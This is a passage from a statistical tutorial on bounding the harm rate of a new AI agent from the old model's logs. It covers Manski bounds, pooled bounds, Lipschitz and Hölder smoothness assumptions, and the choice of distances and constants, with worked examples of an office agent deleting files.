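The same argument covers logged cases that have no label, perhaps because the grader failed on a long transcript or the waiting period isn't over. Let λ be the share of the new model's actions that these cases represent. To compute it, the analyst adds up the importance weights of the unlabelled cases and divides by the total number of logged cases. If ψ1 now counts only harm that a label confirms, then

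ψ1 ≤ harm rate ≤ ψ1 + λ + ρ.

If the office company's 0.2 percentage points came only from labelled cases, and the unlabelled cases represented 3% of the new model's actions, the company's interval would run from 0.2% to 11.2%.

Missing labels widen the interval most when they belong to cases with large weights. In the first version of the folder example, an archiving case has a weight of 0.5 and a deletion has a weight of 4. Ten missing labels among 1,000 cases widen the interval by 0.5 percentage points if they are all for archiving cases, and by 4 percentage points if they are all for deletions. A developer who can't label every case should label the heavily weighted ones first.

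Analysts often avoid this extra width by assuming that outcomes are *missing at random*, which here means that unlabelled cases are as harmful on average as labelled ones of the same kind. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible when researchers only observe a population. It would be a poor assumption for labels that depend on complaints, as the false police tip showed. But the developer can make it true by having a random sample of transcripts read. It can't do this for the unsampled actions, because its logs contain no cases of them.

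### When nobody knows where overlap fails

To measure ρ, the developer needs the old model's probabilities, but a company that used the old model through someone else's interface may have only the logs. Suppose those logs contain five requests to clean up a payroll folder, and the old model deleted nothing in response to any of them. It may never delete anything in payroll folders, or it may do so one time in ten and happened not to in these five cases.

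Lee and Weidner (2026) developed bounds for this situation in *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations*. They illustrate the problem with a simulated sample of 100 people. Each person has a score between 0 and 1, and their chance of treatment is the fourth power of that score. Overlap holds for every score above zero, but nobody in the sample with a score below 0.58 receives the treatment.

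Their method uses small groups of cases that share the same context. To bound the harm probability of deletion from above, take two logged requests with identical contexts. If the old model deleted in neither, the analyst enters the worst possible value, 1. If it deleted in one of them, the analyst enters the outcome of that deletion, and if it deleted in both, the average of the two outcomes. Over many such pairs, the entries average out to

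upper bound = (1 − w) × 1 + w × μ,

where μ is the true harm probability of deletion in that context and w is the chance that a pair contains at least one deletion. For a lower bound, the analyst enters 0 instead of 1 when there is no deletion.

Suppose the old model deletes 30% of the time in this context, and 5% of deletions do harm. Using each case by itself gives an upper bound of 71.5%, which is Manski's treatment bound. A pair of cases has a 51% chance of containing a deletion, which lowers the bound to 51.6%. Groups of ten lower it to 7.7%, and as the groups grow it approaches 5%, the answer that reweighting would give. In a context where the old model never deletes, w is zero for groups of any size, and the upper bound stays at 100%. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance in which contexts the old model never deletes.

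A guess at the old model's probability can tighten the bound without larger groups. If the true probability is p and the guess is g, Lee and Weidner's formula for pairs gives w = 1 − ((g − p)/g)². When p is 30%, a guess of 30% makes w equal to 1, and the bound averages 5% even with pairs. A guess of 50% gives 20.2%. Wrong guesses make the bound wider but never invalid, although a guess that is far too low can push it above 100%. Lee and Weidner's suggested default is the share of all cases in which the action occurred.

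These bounds suit short, repetitive requests better than long conversations, because long conversations seldom produce identical logged contexts. The analyst can group similar contexts, but then has to assume the harm probability is the same within each group. A developer that knows the old model's probabilities should use ψ1 and ρ directly, because the resulting interval is sharp.

### The objection that the bounds are too wide

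Statisticians considered worst-case calculations long before 1989 but lost interest in them. Manski recounts that William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed one in 1954 for surveys with missing answers. In 1977 Cochran played the idea down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. The office company could make the same complaint, because it can't determine from an interval of 0.2% to 8.2% whether a model meets a 1% limit.

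A study of young offenders in Utah shows why this complaint is reasonable and why acting on it too quickly is dangerous. Manski and Daniel Nagin analyzed data on 13,197 juveniles, and *Manski Bounds* (Tabarrok 2008), a set of teaching notes, explains their analysis. Of those sent to residential treatment, 77% offended again within two years, compared with 59% of the others. Without assumptions about how judges chose whom to send, the effect of treatment could be anything from a 56-point reduction in reoffending to a 44-point increase. The data halved the range, which would be 200 points wide without them, but didn't show whether treatment helps or harms.

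Manski and Nagin then tried two assumptions about the judges, each combined with the assumption that treatment works equally well in every district. If judges chose whichever option made reoffending less likely, treatment raised reoffending by 2 to 6 points among juveniles with at least two earlier referrals. If judges sent the worst offenders to treatment, it lowered reoffending in the same group by 11 to 62 points. Both calculations used the same data, so the direction of the estimated effect depended on the assumption about judges.

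Manski replies to the complaint about width that a wide interval is itself a finding, because it shows how much the data leave open. Narrowing it requires an assumption, and Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" states that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained". Manski adds that people who disagree about the assumptions can still agree on the interval that uses none. This matters for a release decision, where the developer's safety team, its sales staff and an outside auditor may have different hunches about the new model. Lordan and Nobari accept that the intervals are wide, but argue that a wide interval can be better than a misleadingly precise estimate when a mistake would have serious consequences.

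Analysts who don't use these bounds often rely on an unexamined assumption. A common variant of reweighting divides the estimate by the mean weight. For the office company, dividing 0.2% by 0.92 gives 0.22%, which is correct only if the unsampled actions are exactly as harmful on average as the sampled ones. This adjustment replaces an interval of 8 percentage points with a single number, though the analyst may think of it as a technical refinement. Analysts can also avoid the interval by reporting the rate for sampled actions alone. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, criticises the equivalent habit among economists, who "sacrifice relevance for certitude" when they estimate an effect only for the group their data cover.

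Still, hardly anyone would believe the upper end of the interval, where every unsampled action does harm. Some of the company's unsampled actions differ from logged ones only in degree, such as deleting forty shared files when the old model never deleted more than thirty. It would be strange if all of these did harm when almost none of the logged ones did. Manski lets analysts use this kind of knowledge, but asks them to start from the interval without assumptions and then show how far each added assumption narrows it. For the office company, an assumption is strong enough if it lowers the maximum average harm probability of the unsampled actions from 100% to below 10%. A limit on how quickly harm probability can change between similar cases might achieve this, provided that the logged cases are close enough to the unsampled ones.

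## How a Lipschitz assumption narrows the bounds

A *Lipschitz* assumption limits how quickly the probability of harm can change between similar cases. With it, the company can use records of the old model deleting thirty shared files to bound the probability of harm from deleting forty.

### A limit on probabilities, not on outcomes

Call a context together with an action a *case*, and let μ(z) be the probability that case z leads to harm. The developer needs a distance d(z, z′) that measures how different two cases are. The assumption is then

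|μ(z) − μ(z′)| ≤ L · d(z, z′) for every pair of cases.

The *Lipschitz constant* L is the most that the probability of harm may change per unit of distance between cases. If L is 0.5 and two cases are 0.1 apart, their harm probabilities differ by at most 5 percentage points. Choosing L and the distance measure takes judgement, so the values below are only illustrations.

The limit applies to the probability of harm because single outcomes can differ even between cases that look identical. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 deletions that are identical in every recorded respect, and ten of them did harm. If harm is coded as 1 and no harm as 0, some deletions that are zero distance apart have outcomes that differ by 1, which no value of L allows. The harm probability is about 1% for all of them, so it stays within the limit. Khan and colleagues point out that any large dataset will contain pairs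 of cases that are close together but have different outcomes by chance. Allowing some slack for chance amounts to limiting the average outcome, which is μ. An *anchor*, meaning a logged case that helps to bound an unsampled one, therefore needs a harm probability estimated from many similar cases or from a fitted model.

Khan and colleagues measure the distance between contexts separately for each action, so they would compare an unsampled deletion only with logged deletions in other contexts. In the folder example where the old model never deletes, there are no logged deletions, and the interval stays at 0.3% to 40.3%. Koo and colleagues measure distance over treatments and background variables together (here, actions and contexts), so an archiving case can be an anchor for a deletion.

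Suppose archiving and deleting the same folder are 0.1 apart, and asking the owner is much further from both. Archiving did harm in 1% of cases, so with L = 0.5, deleting does harm in at most 6%. The new model deletes in 40% of cases, which puts the upper bound on its harm rate at 0.3% + 40% × 6%, or 2.7%. The true rate of 2.3% is inside the interval. With L = 0.3, the upper bound would be 1.9%, which is below the true rate. Nobody could detect that error from the logs, because they contain no deletions.

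### The linear program and its solution

The assumption limits every pair of cases at once, and the developer wants the highest and lowest harm rates that all these limits permit together. Khan and colleagues write this as a *linear program*, which means making a weighted sum as large or as small as possible under linear constraints. Let tᵢ be a candidate value for the harm probability of case i, and let wᵢ be the share of the new model's actions that case i represents. The largest possible ψ2, the harm from unsampled actions, is the maximum of

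Σ wᵢ · tᵢ, summed over the unsampled cases,

under three constraints:

- |tᵢ − tⱼ| ≤ L · d(i, j) for every pair of cases, sampled or not;
- tⱼ = μ̂ⱼ for every anchor j, where μ̂ⱼ is its estimated harm probability;
- 0 ≤ tᵢ ≤ 1 for every case.

The smallest possible ψ2 is the minimum of the same sum.

The developer doesn't need special software to solve this program, because the solution has a simple formula. For each unsampled case i,

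upper bound = the smallest value of μ̂ⱼ + L · d(i, j) over all anchors j, or 1 if that is smaller;

lower bound = the largest value of μ̂ⱼ − L · d(i, j) over all anchors j, or 0 if that is larger.

The maximum of ψ2 is the sum of the upper bounds, each multiplied by its wᵢ, and the minimum is the same sum with the lower bounds.

The program has no solution if the anchors break the limit. For example, suppose two anchors are 0.05 apart and have harm probabilities of 1% and 6%. With L = 0.5, the probabilities can differ by at most 2.5 percentage points, but they differ by 5. The formula would still return a number, so the developer should check the anchors first. Khan and colleagues recommend estimating the anchors with a smooth method, such as splines. Predictions from decision trees change in jumps, so they may satisfy the limit only if L is large.

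### The office company's new interval

The company's unsampled actions make up 8% of what its new model does. Suppose half of them, such as deleting forty shared files, are close to logged actions, at a distance of 0.05. The other half, such as emptying a whole department's folder, are further away, at 0.4. The relevant anchors for both groups have a harm probability of 1%, and L is 0.5.

| | Near half | Far half |
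|---|---|---|
| Share of the new model's actions | 4% | 4% |
| Distance to the anchors | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Upper bound on harm probability | 1% + 2.5% = 3.5% | 1% + 20% = 21% |
| Lower bound on harm probability | 0% | 0% |
| Most it can add to the harm rate | 0.14 points | 0.84 points |

The two halves together add at most 0.98 percentage points to the 0.2 from sampled actions, so the harm rate is between 0.2% and 1.18%. Without the Lipschitz assumption, the interval is 0.2% to 8.2%.

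This interval is about an eighth as wide, but it still contains the 1% limit. To bring the upper bound below the limit, the company needed an assumption that kept the average harm probability of the unsampled actions under 10%, and this one keeps it under 12.25%. Most of the excess comes from the more distant half of those actions. If all the unsampled actions were at a distance of 0.05, the upper bound would be 0.48%, and the company could release the model.

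The lower end of the interval hasn't moved. It rises only if some anchor's harm probability is greater than L times its distance from an unsampled case. With anchors at 1% and L = 0.5, that distance must be less than 0.02. When harm is rare, a Lipschitz assumption helps mostly by lowering the upper bound. The calculation also treats the anchors' 1% harm probability as exact, and allowing for error in it would widen the interval.

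### Why unsampled cases do not constrain each other

The formula uses only the anchors, although the program also limits the difference between any two unsampled cases. Chaining these limits, so that an anchor limits one unsampled case and that case limits the next, might seem to give a tighter bound.

With the company's numbers, comparing a far case with a near case can't lower the far case's limit. Suppose both have the same anchor, with the near case 0.05 away from it and the far case 0.4 away. Compared directly with the anchor, the near case has a harm probability of at most 3.5% and the far case at most 21%. The two cases must be at least 0.35 apart, because otherwise the route from the anchor through the near case would be shorter than the direct distance of 0.4. That gap adds at least 17.5 percentage points to the near case's 3.5%, so the far case's limit by this route is at least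 21%.

The general proof uses the *triangle inequality*, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For an anchor j and two unsampled cases i and k, d(i, j) ≤ d(i, k) + d(k, j). Multiplying by L and adding μ̂ⱼ gives

μ̂ⱼ + L · d(i, j) ≤ [μ̂ⱼ + L · d(k, j)] + L · d(i, k).

The left side is the limit on case i that comes directly from the anchor, and the right side is the limit that comes from the anchor through case k. The direct limit is always at least as tight.

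It remains to show that all the unsampled cases can reach their upper bounds at the same time. Write Uᵢ for the upper bound of case i, and let j be the anchor that determines Uₖ. The inequality then gives Uᵢ ≤ Uₖ + L · d(i, k). If Uₖ is 1, this holds because Uᵢ is at most 1. The same is true with i and k exchanged, so the two upper bounds differ by at most L · d(i, k). An anchor and an unsampled case also stay within this limit, provided the anchors do so among themselves. Setting every unsampled case to its upper bound therefore satisfies every constraint, and no case can go higher, so this gives the program's maximum. The same argument with lower bounds and the inequalities reversed gives the minimum.

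Khan and colleagues call this the "no-interaction property" and describe the resulting formula as surprising, because linear programs don't generally have one. The underlying result is the McShane–Whitney theorem, which Edward McShane and Hassler Whitney found independently (Petrakis, 2018, *McShane-Whitney extensions in constructive analysis*). If a function on part of a space has Lipschitz constant L, it has a smallest and a largest extension to the whole space with the same constant, and every other such extension lies between them. Those two extensions are the formulas above, before the cut-offs at 0 and 1. Petrakis proves that extending a function in two stages gives the same result as extending it in one. For the developer, this means that adding more unsampled cases to the program never tightens the bounds on the others, and that only new anchors can.

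### The saving in computation

A program with n cases has about n²/2 pairwise constraints. Khan and colleagues put the worst case for solving it at the order of n⁵ operations, while the formula needs about n², one for each pair of cases. For 100,000 cases on a computer that performs a billion operations per second, n² operations take ten seconds and n⁵ take over 300 million years.

The n⁵ figure is too high. Khan and colleagues get it by assuming that the running time of the algorithm in Lee and Sidford's *Efficient Inverse Maintenance and Faster Algorithms for Linear Programming* (2015) grows as the number of constraints to the power of 2.5. But the running time depends on the smaller of the number of variables and the number of constraints, and on how many nonzero entries the constraints contain. This program has only n variables, and each pairwise constraint involves two of them, so the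 time grows roughly as n^2.5. At the same speed, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, solving the program would take just under an hour.

The formula still takes much less computation than a general solver, which would have to handle five billion constraints. The formula needs only the distances between unsampled cases and anchors. If the company runs its new model on 2,000 logged contexts and finds 160 unsampled actions, it has to compute 16 million distances, one from each unsampled action to each of its 100,000 logged cases.

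### Sharpness, and the return to Manski's bounds

No method can give a narrower interval under the same assumption. The proof again uses two worlds with identical logs. In one, the harm probability of every unsampled case equals its upper bound, and in the other it equals its lower bound. Both worlds satisfy the Lipschitz limit, by the triangle inequality argument above, so both are consistent with the logs and the assumption. The rates in between are also possible, because the limit still holds if every unsampled case has a harm probability the same fraction of the way from its lower to its upper bound.

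The published proof needs a small repair when the outcome is harm, which is either 0 or 1. Khan and colleagues construct the extreme world by giving each unsampled case an outcome equal to its bound, such as 0.21. Setting the outcome to 1 with probability 21% and to 0 otherwise gives the same average, and the rest of the proof still holds.

Strictly, the interval is sharp for unlimited logs, where every case the old model could produce is available as an anchor. A real log has fewer anchors, so its interval would be somewhat wider even if the anchors' harm probabilities were known exactly. Khan and colleagues prove that this extra width shrinks to zero as the log grows, provided that the anchor estimates become accurate and the log leaves no part of the sampled region empty. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the remaining width as evidence that "the method is not strong enough".

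Raising L widens the interval until it equals Manski's worst-case interval. In the company's example, the upper bound reaches 100% for the far half when L is about 2.5 and for the near half when L is 19.8. For L of 19.8 or more, the interval is 0.2% to 8.2%. Manski's bounds are the special case L = ∞, which puts no limit on how fast harm probability can change. A Lipschitz limit therefore never makes the interval wider than Manski's, but if L is too small, the interval may miss the true harm rate.

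### Hölder smoothness and monotonicity

*Hölder* continuity is a variant that replaces the distance with a power of the distance:

|μ(z) − μ(z′)| ≤ L · d(z, z′)^α.

With α = ½, harm probability may change quickly over short distances and more slowly over long ones. This could suit an office agent if small differences matter a great deal, such as whether a folder is used by one person or shared by two. The no-interaction property holds for any α between 0 and 1, so the developer can still use the simple formula, although Khan and colleagues write that the property fails under Hölder continuity.

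The proof needs only the triangle inequality, so it is enough to show that distance^α satisfies it. Take two steps of lengths a and b, and let s = a/(a + b). Since s lies between 0 and 1, raising it to a power of at most 1 can't make it smaller, so s^α ≥ s and (1 − s)^α ≥ 1 − s. Adding the two gives s^α + (1 − s)^α ≥ 1, and multiplying by (a + b)^α gives

a^α + b^α ≥ (a + b)^α.

A detour is therefore still never shorter than the direct route, so the earlier proof works with d^α in place of d. Petrakis also notes that the McShane–Whitney construction extends to Hölder functions of any order up to 1. With α = ½ and L = 0.5, the company's near cases would have a harm probability of at most 12.2% and its far cases at most 32.6%. The upper bound on the harm rate would be about 2.0%.

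The property fails when α is above 1. With α = 2, a direct distance of 0.4 counts as 0.16, but two steps of 0.2 count as 0.04 each, or 0.08 together, so going through an intermediate case gives a tighter limit. Khan and colleagues may have meant a broader usage in statistics, where a Hölder order above 1 limits how quickly a function's slope changes. An earlier version of their paper lists Hölder continuity among "stronger smoothness assumptions", which fits that reading.

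Combining a Lipschitz limit with *monotonicity*, the assumption that harm probability never falls as some quantity rises, breaks the property. The company might assume, for example, that deleting more files from a folder with more users is never safer. Khan and colleagues show that monotonicity alone preserves the property, but adding a Lipschitz limit means that unsampled cases can constrain each other.

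Their three-case counterexample concerns a lower bound. The example here reverses it to give an upper bound, which is more relevant to harm. Case A is an anchor with a harm probability of 1%. Case B is unsampled and involves fewer files and fewer users than A, so by monotonicity its harm probability is also at most 1%. Case C, also unsampled, involves fewer files than A but more users, so monotonicity gives no direct comparison between A and C. If C is 0.1 from A and the Lipschitz constant L is 0.5, the direct limit on C is 6%. But if C is only 0.02 from B, going through B lowers the limit to 2%, even though nobody has observed an outcome for B.

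Khan and colleagues expect such combinations to require solving the linear program numerically, but this one has a faster solution because every constraint still limits how far one case's value can exceed another's. The highest possible value for a case is the smallest sum of an anchor's value and the length of a path from that anchor to the case. Each step in a path has a length of L times the distance between its two cases, or zero if monotonicity rules out an increase. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds all these bounds in about n² operations, so a developer who finds monotonicity plausible can use it without much extra computation.

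### Using only the nearest anchor

A simpler method compares each unsampled case only with its nearest anchor. Its bounds are valid because every anchor gives a valid limit, but they can be wider than necessary.

Suppose an unsampled deletion is 0.05 from an anchor with a harm probability of 3%, and 0.06 from another, in a different direction, with a harm probability of 0.5%. With L = 0.5, the nearest anchor limits the deletion's harm probability to between 0.5% and 5.5%, and the other limits it to between 0% and 3.5%. Both limits must hold, so the all-anchor interval is 0.5% to 3.5%. The company's interval of 0.2% to 1.18% is the same whether it uses the nearest anchor or all of them, because all the relevant anchors have a harm probability of 1%, so the nearest one gives the narrowest interval.

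Koo and colleagues prove that, when only one anchor is used per case, the nearest anchor gives the narrowest interval. Before any cut-off at 0 or 1, the interval is 2L times the distance to the anchor wide. But a harm limit concerns the interval's upper end, and the example shows that the narrowest interval doesn't always have the lowest upper end.

Koo and colleagues add that the two methods agree when there is a single continuous variable. This depends on the sampled region being convex, as they require, so that all the other anchors lie behind the nearest one. The region is not convex if the old model deleted up to 30 files or more than 1,000, but never a number in between. A deletion of 200 files then has anchors on both sides, and the further one may give the tighter limit.

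The wider bounds are faster to compute, which is one reason to accept them. Once the developer has found each case's nearest anchor, trying another value of L takes only one short calculation per case. Khan and colleagues also describe search algorithms that find an anchor at most twice as far away as the nearest one, using roughly n^(8/7) operations in total when the number of variables is moderate. An imperfect search can widen the interval but can't invalidate it. The nearest-anchor formula in Khan and colleagues' appendix omits the L in front of the distance, so using it as printed gives an interval that is too narrow whenever L is above 1. Koo and colleagues use one anchor per case because confidence intervals are much harder to construct for the all-anchor bounds.

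### A test on news clicks

Khan and colleagues tried their bounds on records from Yahoo's front page. Over ten days in May 2009, the site showed visitors a featured article picked at random from a pool and recorded whether they clicked. Overlap therefore holds for any other method of choosing articles from the pool, so these records can give a benchmark estimate of that method's click rate.

The researchers deliberately created a gap in one hour of data, which contained 16,628 visits. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe each visitor, and one of them is correlated with clicking. Their logging policy can show any article to visitors for whom that number is above 0.5. Everyone else sees only articles from the half of the pool that the researchers expected to perform well. They simulated this policy by keeping only 10,086 of the visits.

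The target policies lower the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.35, 0.3 or 0.25. A visitor who scores between the new cut-off and 0.5 may then see an article from the weaker half, which the logging policy would never have shown them. The anchors for these visitors are visitors above 0.5 who could have seen the same article. Khan and colleagues estimated click probabilities with a logistic regression and used the straight-line distance between visitors' five numbers.

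| New cut-off | Data points with an overlap violation | Reduction in width compared with Manski's bounds, at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |

Setting L = 1 removes most of the width between the bounds, because the visitors in the gap are at most 0.25 below the old cut-off on the number that defines the gap. It would place no limit on the difference between two visitors' click probabilities if they differed by the full range on one number and agreed on the rest. The reduction in width is smallest for the lowest cut-off, which adds the visitors furthest from the logged ones. Even these visitors are closer on the cut-off number than the company's far cases, which are at a distance of 0.4.

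Imputation with the fitted model alone overestimated the target policies' click rates, and by more at lower cut-offs. The Lipschitz intervals were also wider at those cut-offs, as a developer would want.

However, the intervals matched the benchmark poorly. They consistently overlapped its 95% confidence interval only for the larger values of L, and then only slightly. Khan and colleagues attribute this to error in estimating ψ1, the part of the click rate that comes from sampled actions. They point out that Manski's intervals overlapped the benchmark just as little, even though their assumption, that a click is either 0 or 1, is certainly true.

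This explanation is reasonable, since both intervals start from the same ψ1 and an error in it shifts them equally. But it also makes the experiment a weak test of the Lipschitz assumption. When an interval with a small L misses the benchmark, the cause could be the error in ψ1 or an L that is too small, and the results don't show which. An error in the office company's 0.2% would likewise move both ends of its interval.

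Simulations give clearer evidence, because the researchers know the true answer. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) tests a related method that estimates a treatment effect and applies a Lipschitz limit where overlap fails. As overlap got worse, confidence intervals from a standard estimator missed the true effect much more often. The Lipschitz intervals for the region without overlap contained the true value in every run. Combining them with estimates from the rest of the data gave intervals that were still reliable and considerably narrower than fully conservative ones. The researchers took L from the 95th percentile of the slopes of the underlying effect, but a developer can't measure those slopes in the unsampled region because it has no outcomes there.

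## Choosing the distance and the Lipschitz constant

The office company's interval of 0.2% to 1.18% depends on three numbers that did not come from its logs: the distances of 0.05 and 0.4, and the Lipschitz constant of 0.5. If the distance for emptying a department's folder were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the upper bound would be 1.98%. The company therefore has to be able to defend each number.

### Which cases can be anchors

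Khan and colleagues require an anchor to involve the same action. Under that rule, the company has no anchors for deleting forty shared files, and its interval goes back to Manski's 0.2% to 8.2%. The rule works when the old model took an action in some contexts and avoided it in others, for example if it deleted thirty files in private folders but never in shared ones. Khan and colleagues don't set limits on how harm changes between actions, and leave that to future work.

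The company's interval uses the joint distance from Koo and colleagues, which needs a stronger assumption. This assumption includes the limit for a fixed action and adds a claim about what happens when the action changes. That claim is easy to accept when the action changes from thirty files to forty, but much harder to accept when it changes from archiving to deleting. Koo and colleagues designed their method for pesticide exposures, which vary continuously. There is no intermediate action between archiving a file and deleting it, so any distance between the two is a guess about how different their consequences can be.

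Koo and colleagues allow no comparison between true categories. In their study, a woman's anchors come only from women with the same level of education, and each education group may also have its own L. The company could likewise treat each tool as a category, so that only deletions are anchors for deletions.

The drawback is that some actions will have no anchor, and the upper bound counts each of these as a certain harm. The 1% limit leaves 0.8 percentage points for all unsampled actions together. If 1% of the new model's actions used a tool that the old model didn't have, the company could not certify the limit, whatever L it chose.

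### A distance based on consequences

Only the product of L and the distance enters the bound, so doubling every distance and halving L leaves the bound unchanged. A value of L therefore can't be interpreted until the developer defines the unit of distance. Koo and colleagues divide each variable by its standard deviation in the data. In their main analysis, L is 0.15, which lets the risk of high blood pressure differ by up to 15 percentage points when one variable changes by one standard deviation.

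This convention suits an agent's logs less well. If the old model only deleted files that had a backup, the variable "has a backup" never varied, so its standard deviation is zero and we can't divide by it. Yet the developer should worry about a new model that deletes files without a backup.

Koo and colleagues also describe a version with a separate constant for each variable, in which the allowed changes add up. Its advantage is that engineers can supply the constants. Suppose they say that deleting ten times as many files could raise the harm probability by at most 20 percentage points, and that having ten times as many people use the folder could raise it by at most 10. On a logarithmic scale, going from 30 to 40 files is an eighth of a tenfold increase, which allows a rise of 2.5 points. If a department's folder has five times as many files and four times as many users as the nearest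 logged case, the allowed rise for emptying it is 14 points for the files and 6 for the users, or 20 in total.

These are the same allowances as L = 0.5 gives with distances of 0.05 and 0.4, so the company could have obtained its figures this way. The simple formula for the bounds still applies, because a weighted sum of absolute differences satisfies the triangle inequality. The engineers may be wrong, but another engineer can dispute "20 points for ten times as many files", which hardly anyone could do with "0.5 per unit of distance".

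### Harm can jump between similar texts

The distance between text embeddings can be small even when two cases have very different harm probabilities, although using it would save the developer this work because a computer can calculate it for any pair. For example, the commands to delete a folder and one of its subfolders look almost alike. If their embeddings are 0.02 apart and their harm probabilities are 60.5% for the folder and 0.5% for the subfolder, L must be at least 30. With L = 30, the subfolder command sets no upper limit below 100% on any case more than about 0.033 away. A single pair like this makes the bounds nearly useless everywhere. Such pairs are a recognised hazard, and *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, counts acting on the wrong target as a type of unsafe action.

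Recent measurements suggest that plain embedding distance predicts safety poorly when the topic is held fixed. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) scored responses by their similarity to the average safe response, using four embedding models and two collections of responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The score ranked a safe response above an unsafe one between 46% and 55% of the time, which is about chance. Safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt share a topic, and the topic dominates the embedding.

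The embeddings did contain information about safety. When Kadadekar scored the same responses along the line from the average unsafe response to the average safe one, the ranking was right 59% to 74% of the time. A linear classifier trained on the labels reached 63% to 84%. This supports using a distance that gives more weight to the directions in which harm changes.

Semantic caches provide a second body of evidence. They save computation by returning a stored answer when a new query's embedding is close enough to that of an old one. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) reports that with a required cosine similarity of 0.80, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, the error rate was 11.4% on one set of queries and 34.3% on another set made up of short searches. At 0.99, the rates were still 2.68% and 1.37%. According to *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026),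 adding a constraint to a question can change the correct answer while hardly moving the question's embedding. The path in a deletion command is a constraint of this kind, although a wrong answer is not the same as harm.

*HarmProfile* (2026), a study of harmful outputs from leading models, reports more favourable results. Most categories of harm form coherent clusters in its embedding space, although fraud and illicit activity partly overlap with others. So embeddings capture what kind of harm a text involves, but the company needs to know how close its harmless cases lie to harmful ones. None of these studies estimates a Lipschitz constant for harm.

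An action can become harmful even when its text stays the same. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, wrote 24 scenarios in which one change in the system's state makes a cautious action harmful. In one, a background process on a file server is writing heavily to disk, and the agent logs this and waits for a person to review it. That is reasonable if the process is the nightly compression job. It is disastrous if the process is encrypting files, as in the changed version, where more than 4,000 files have changed in 90 seconds. Three automatic safeguards given only the action caught none of the 24 harmful actions, while a model also given the system's state caught all of them. Choi and Kwon built these cases to flip, so the result doesn't show how common such cases are. But if the distance leaves out the state, it is zero between the two versions of a scenario, and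 no value of L allows their harm probabilities to differ.

### If the developer uses embeddings anyway

A developer who still wants to use embeddings should avoid two technical errors. One is reusing an L from a different embedding model. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) compares two models, MiniLM and gte-base. In MiniLM, a cosine similarity of 0.55 is typical of a query and its nearest neighbour. In gte-base, two queries picked at random are on average more similar than that, and the equivalent value is 0.85. These similarities correspond to straight-line distances of 0.95 in MiniLM and 0.55 in gte-base, so L would have to be about 1.7 times as large in gte-base to allow the same change in harm.

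The other error is to define distance as one minus the cosine similarity. For embeddings of length 1, this equals half the *square* of the straight-line distance, and the simple formula for the bounds fails for squared distances. Taken literally, the Lipschitz assumption would also force harm probability to be constant, because a long step can be split into many tiny ones whose squares add up to almost nothing. Using the straight-line distance, which is the square root of 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity), avoids both problems.

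Kadadekar's results might encourage a developer to train the distance on harm labels, but the trained distance can miss features that matter for the new model's actions. Training gives weight to the features that predicted harm in the logs. If the old model never deleted anything from a department-wide folder, training has no data showing that a deletion is more harmful when the folder is widely shared. The trained distance would then place the new model's most worrying deletions, those from widely shared folders, close to harmless logged ones. The developer should add such features by hand.

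Another option is to apply the Lipschitz limit to the errors of a model that predicts harm, instead of to harm itself. Xiang and colleagues assume that the difference between a human label and an automatic grader's score changes at a limited rate across embeddings. They expect this difference to vary more smoothly than the label, because a good grader accounts for most of the label's variation. For the two deletion commands, a grader that correctly took file paths into account would predict the jump in harm, and only its error would have to be smooth. The grader must also be good in the unsampled region.

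### Making room for a few jumps

The bounds can still hold when some pairs of cases violate the Lipschitz condition. They compare unsampled cases only with anchors, so a jump between two unsampled cases doesn't affect them. They also concern an average, so the developer can set aside a small share of the new model's actions and assume they all do harm. If at most 3% of the company's near cases are on the wrong side of a jump, those cases make up at most 0.12% of all the new model's actions. Adding 0.12 percentage points to the upper bound, which raises it to 1.30%, covers them whatever their true harm probability is. The 3% is an assumption, but it lets the company choose L for ordinary cases instead of making it large enough for the worst pair of commands it can think of.

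In one simulation, Koo and colleagues' method tolerated a violation of the Lipschitz assumption. The outcome's slope grew without limit, so no L was correct everywhere, but their confidence intervals still contained the true value at least as often as they should. They suggest that the slope may have stayed within L in the bounded region that contained nearly all of the new policy's cases.

### Ruling out values of L

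The logs can show that an L is too small. Suppose they contain 1,000 deletions of one kind, of which 10 did harm, and 1,000 of another kind at a distance of 0.05, of which 60 did harm. The harm probabilities differ by 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 6.6. Dividing the lower limit by 0.05 gives a slope of at least 0.68, which rules out L = 0.5. With only 100 deletions of each kind and the same proportions, the confidence interval would just include zero, so the logs would not rule out any value of L.

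Khan and colleagues show this effect of sample size in an experiment with the Yeast dataset, which describes each protein by eight numbers between 0 and 1 and assigns it to a class. The action is a guess at the class, and the outcome is 1 if the guess is right. The target policy draws its guesses from a fitted classifier's probabilities. The logging policy uses the same probabilities but sets any below 5% to zero, which creates the gap. They simulated 10,000 logs of each size and counted how often the interval contained the target policy's true success rate, give or take 0.01. The bracketed figures in the table give the share of runs in which the fitted outcome model satisfied the Lipschitz limit.

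| L | 1,000 cases | 5,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% (78.5%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| 2 | 59.7% (100%) | 85.9% (99.5%) | 9.5% (10.6%) |
| 3 | 64.6% (100%) | 89.7% (100%) | 96.9% (100%) |
| 5 | 70.6% (100%) | 93.1% (100%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| ∞ (Manski) | 75.0% (100%) | 95.6% (100%) | 99.2% (100%) |

With L = 2, coverage rises to 85.9% and then falls to 9.5% at 10,000 cases, because the fitted model's predictions broke the limit in nearly nine runs out of ten. No interval exists in those runs, and Khan and colleagues count them as misses. The intervals that did exist contained the truth about 90% of the time. With 1,000 cases, L = 2 passed the check in every run, so an analyst with a log of that size would have had no warning. It probably passed because the researchers used a regularised model, which keeps its predictions fairly flat until there is enough data to justify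 a steeper curve.

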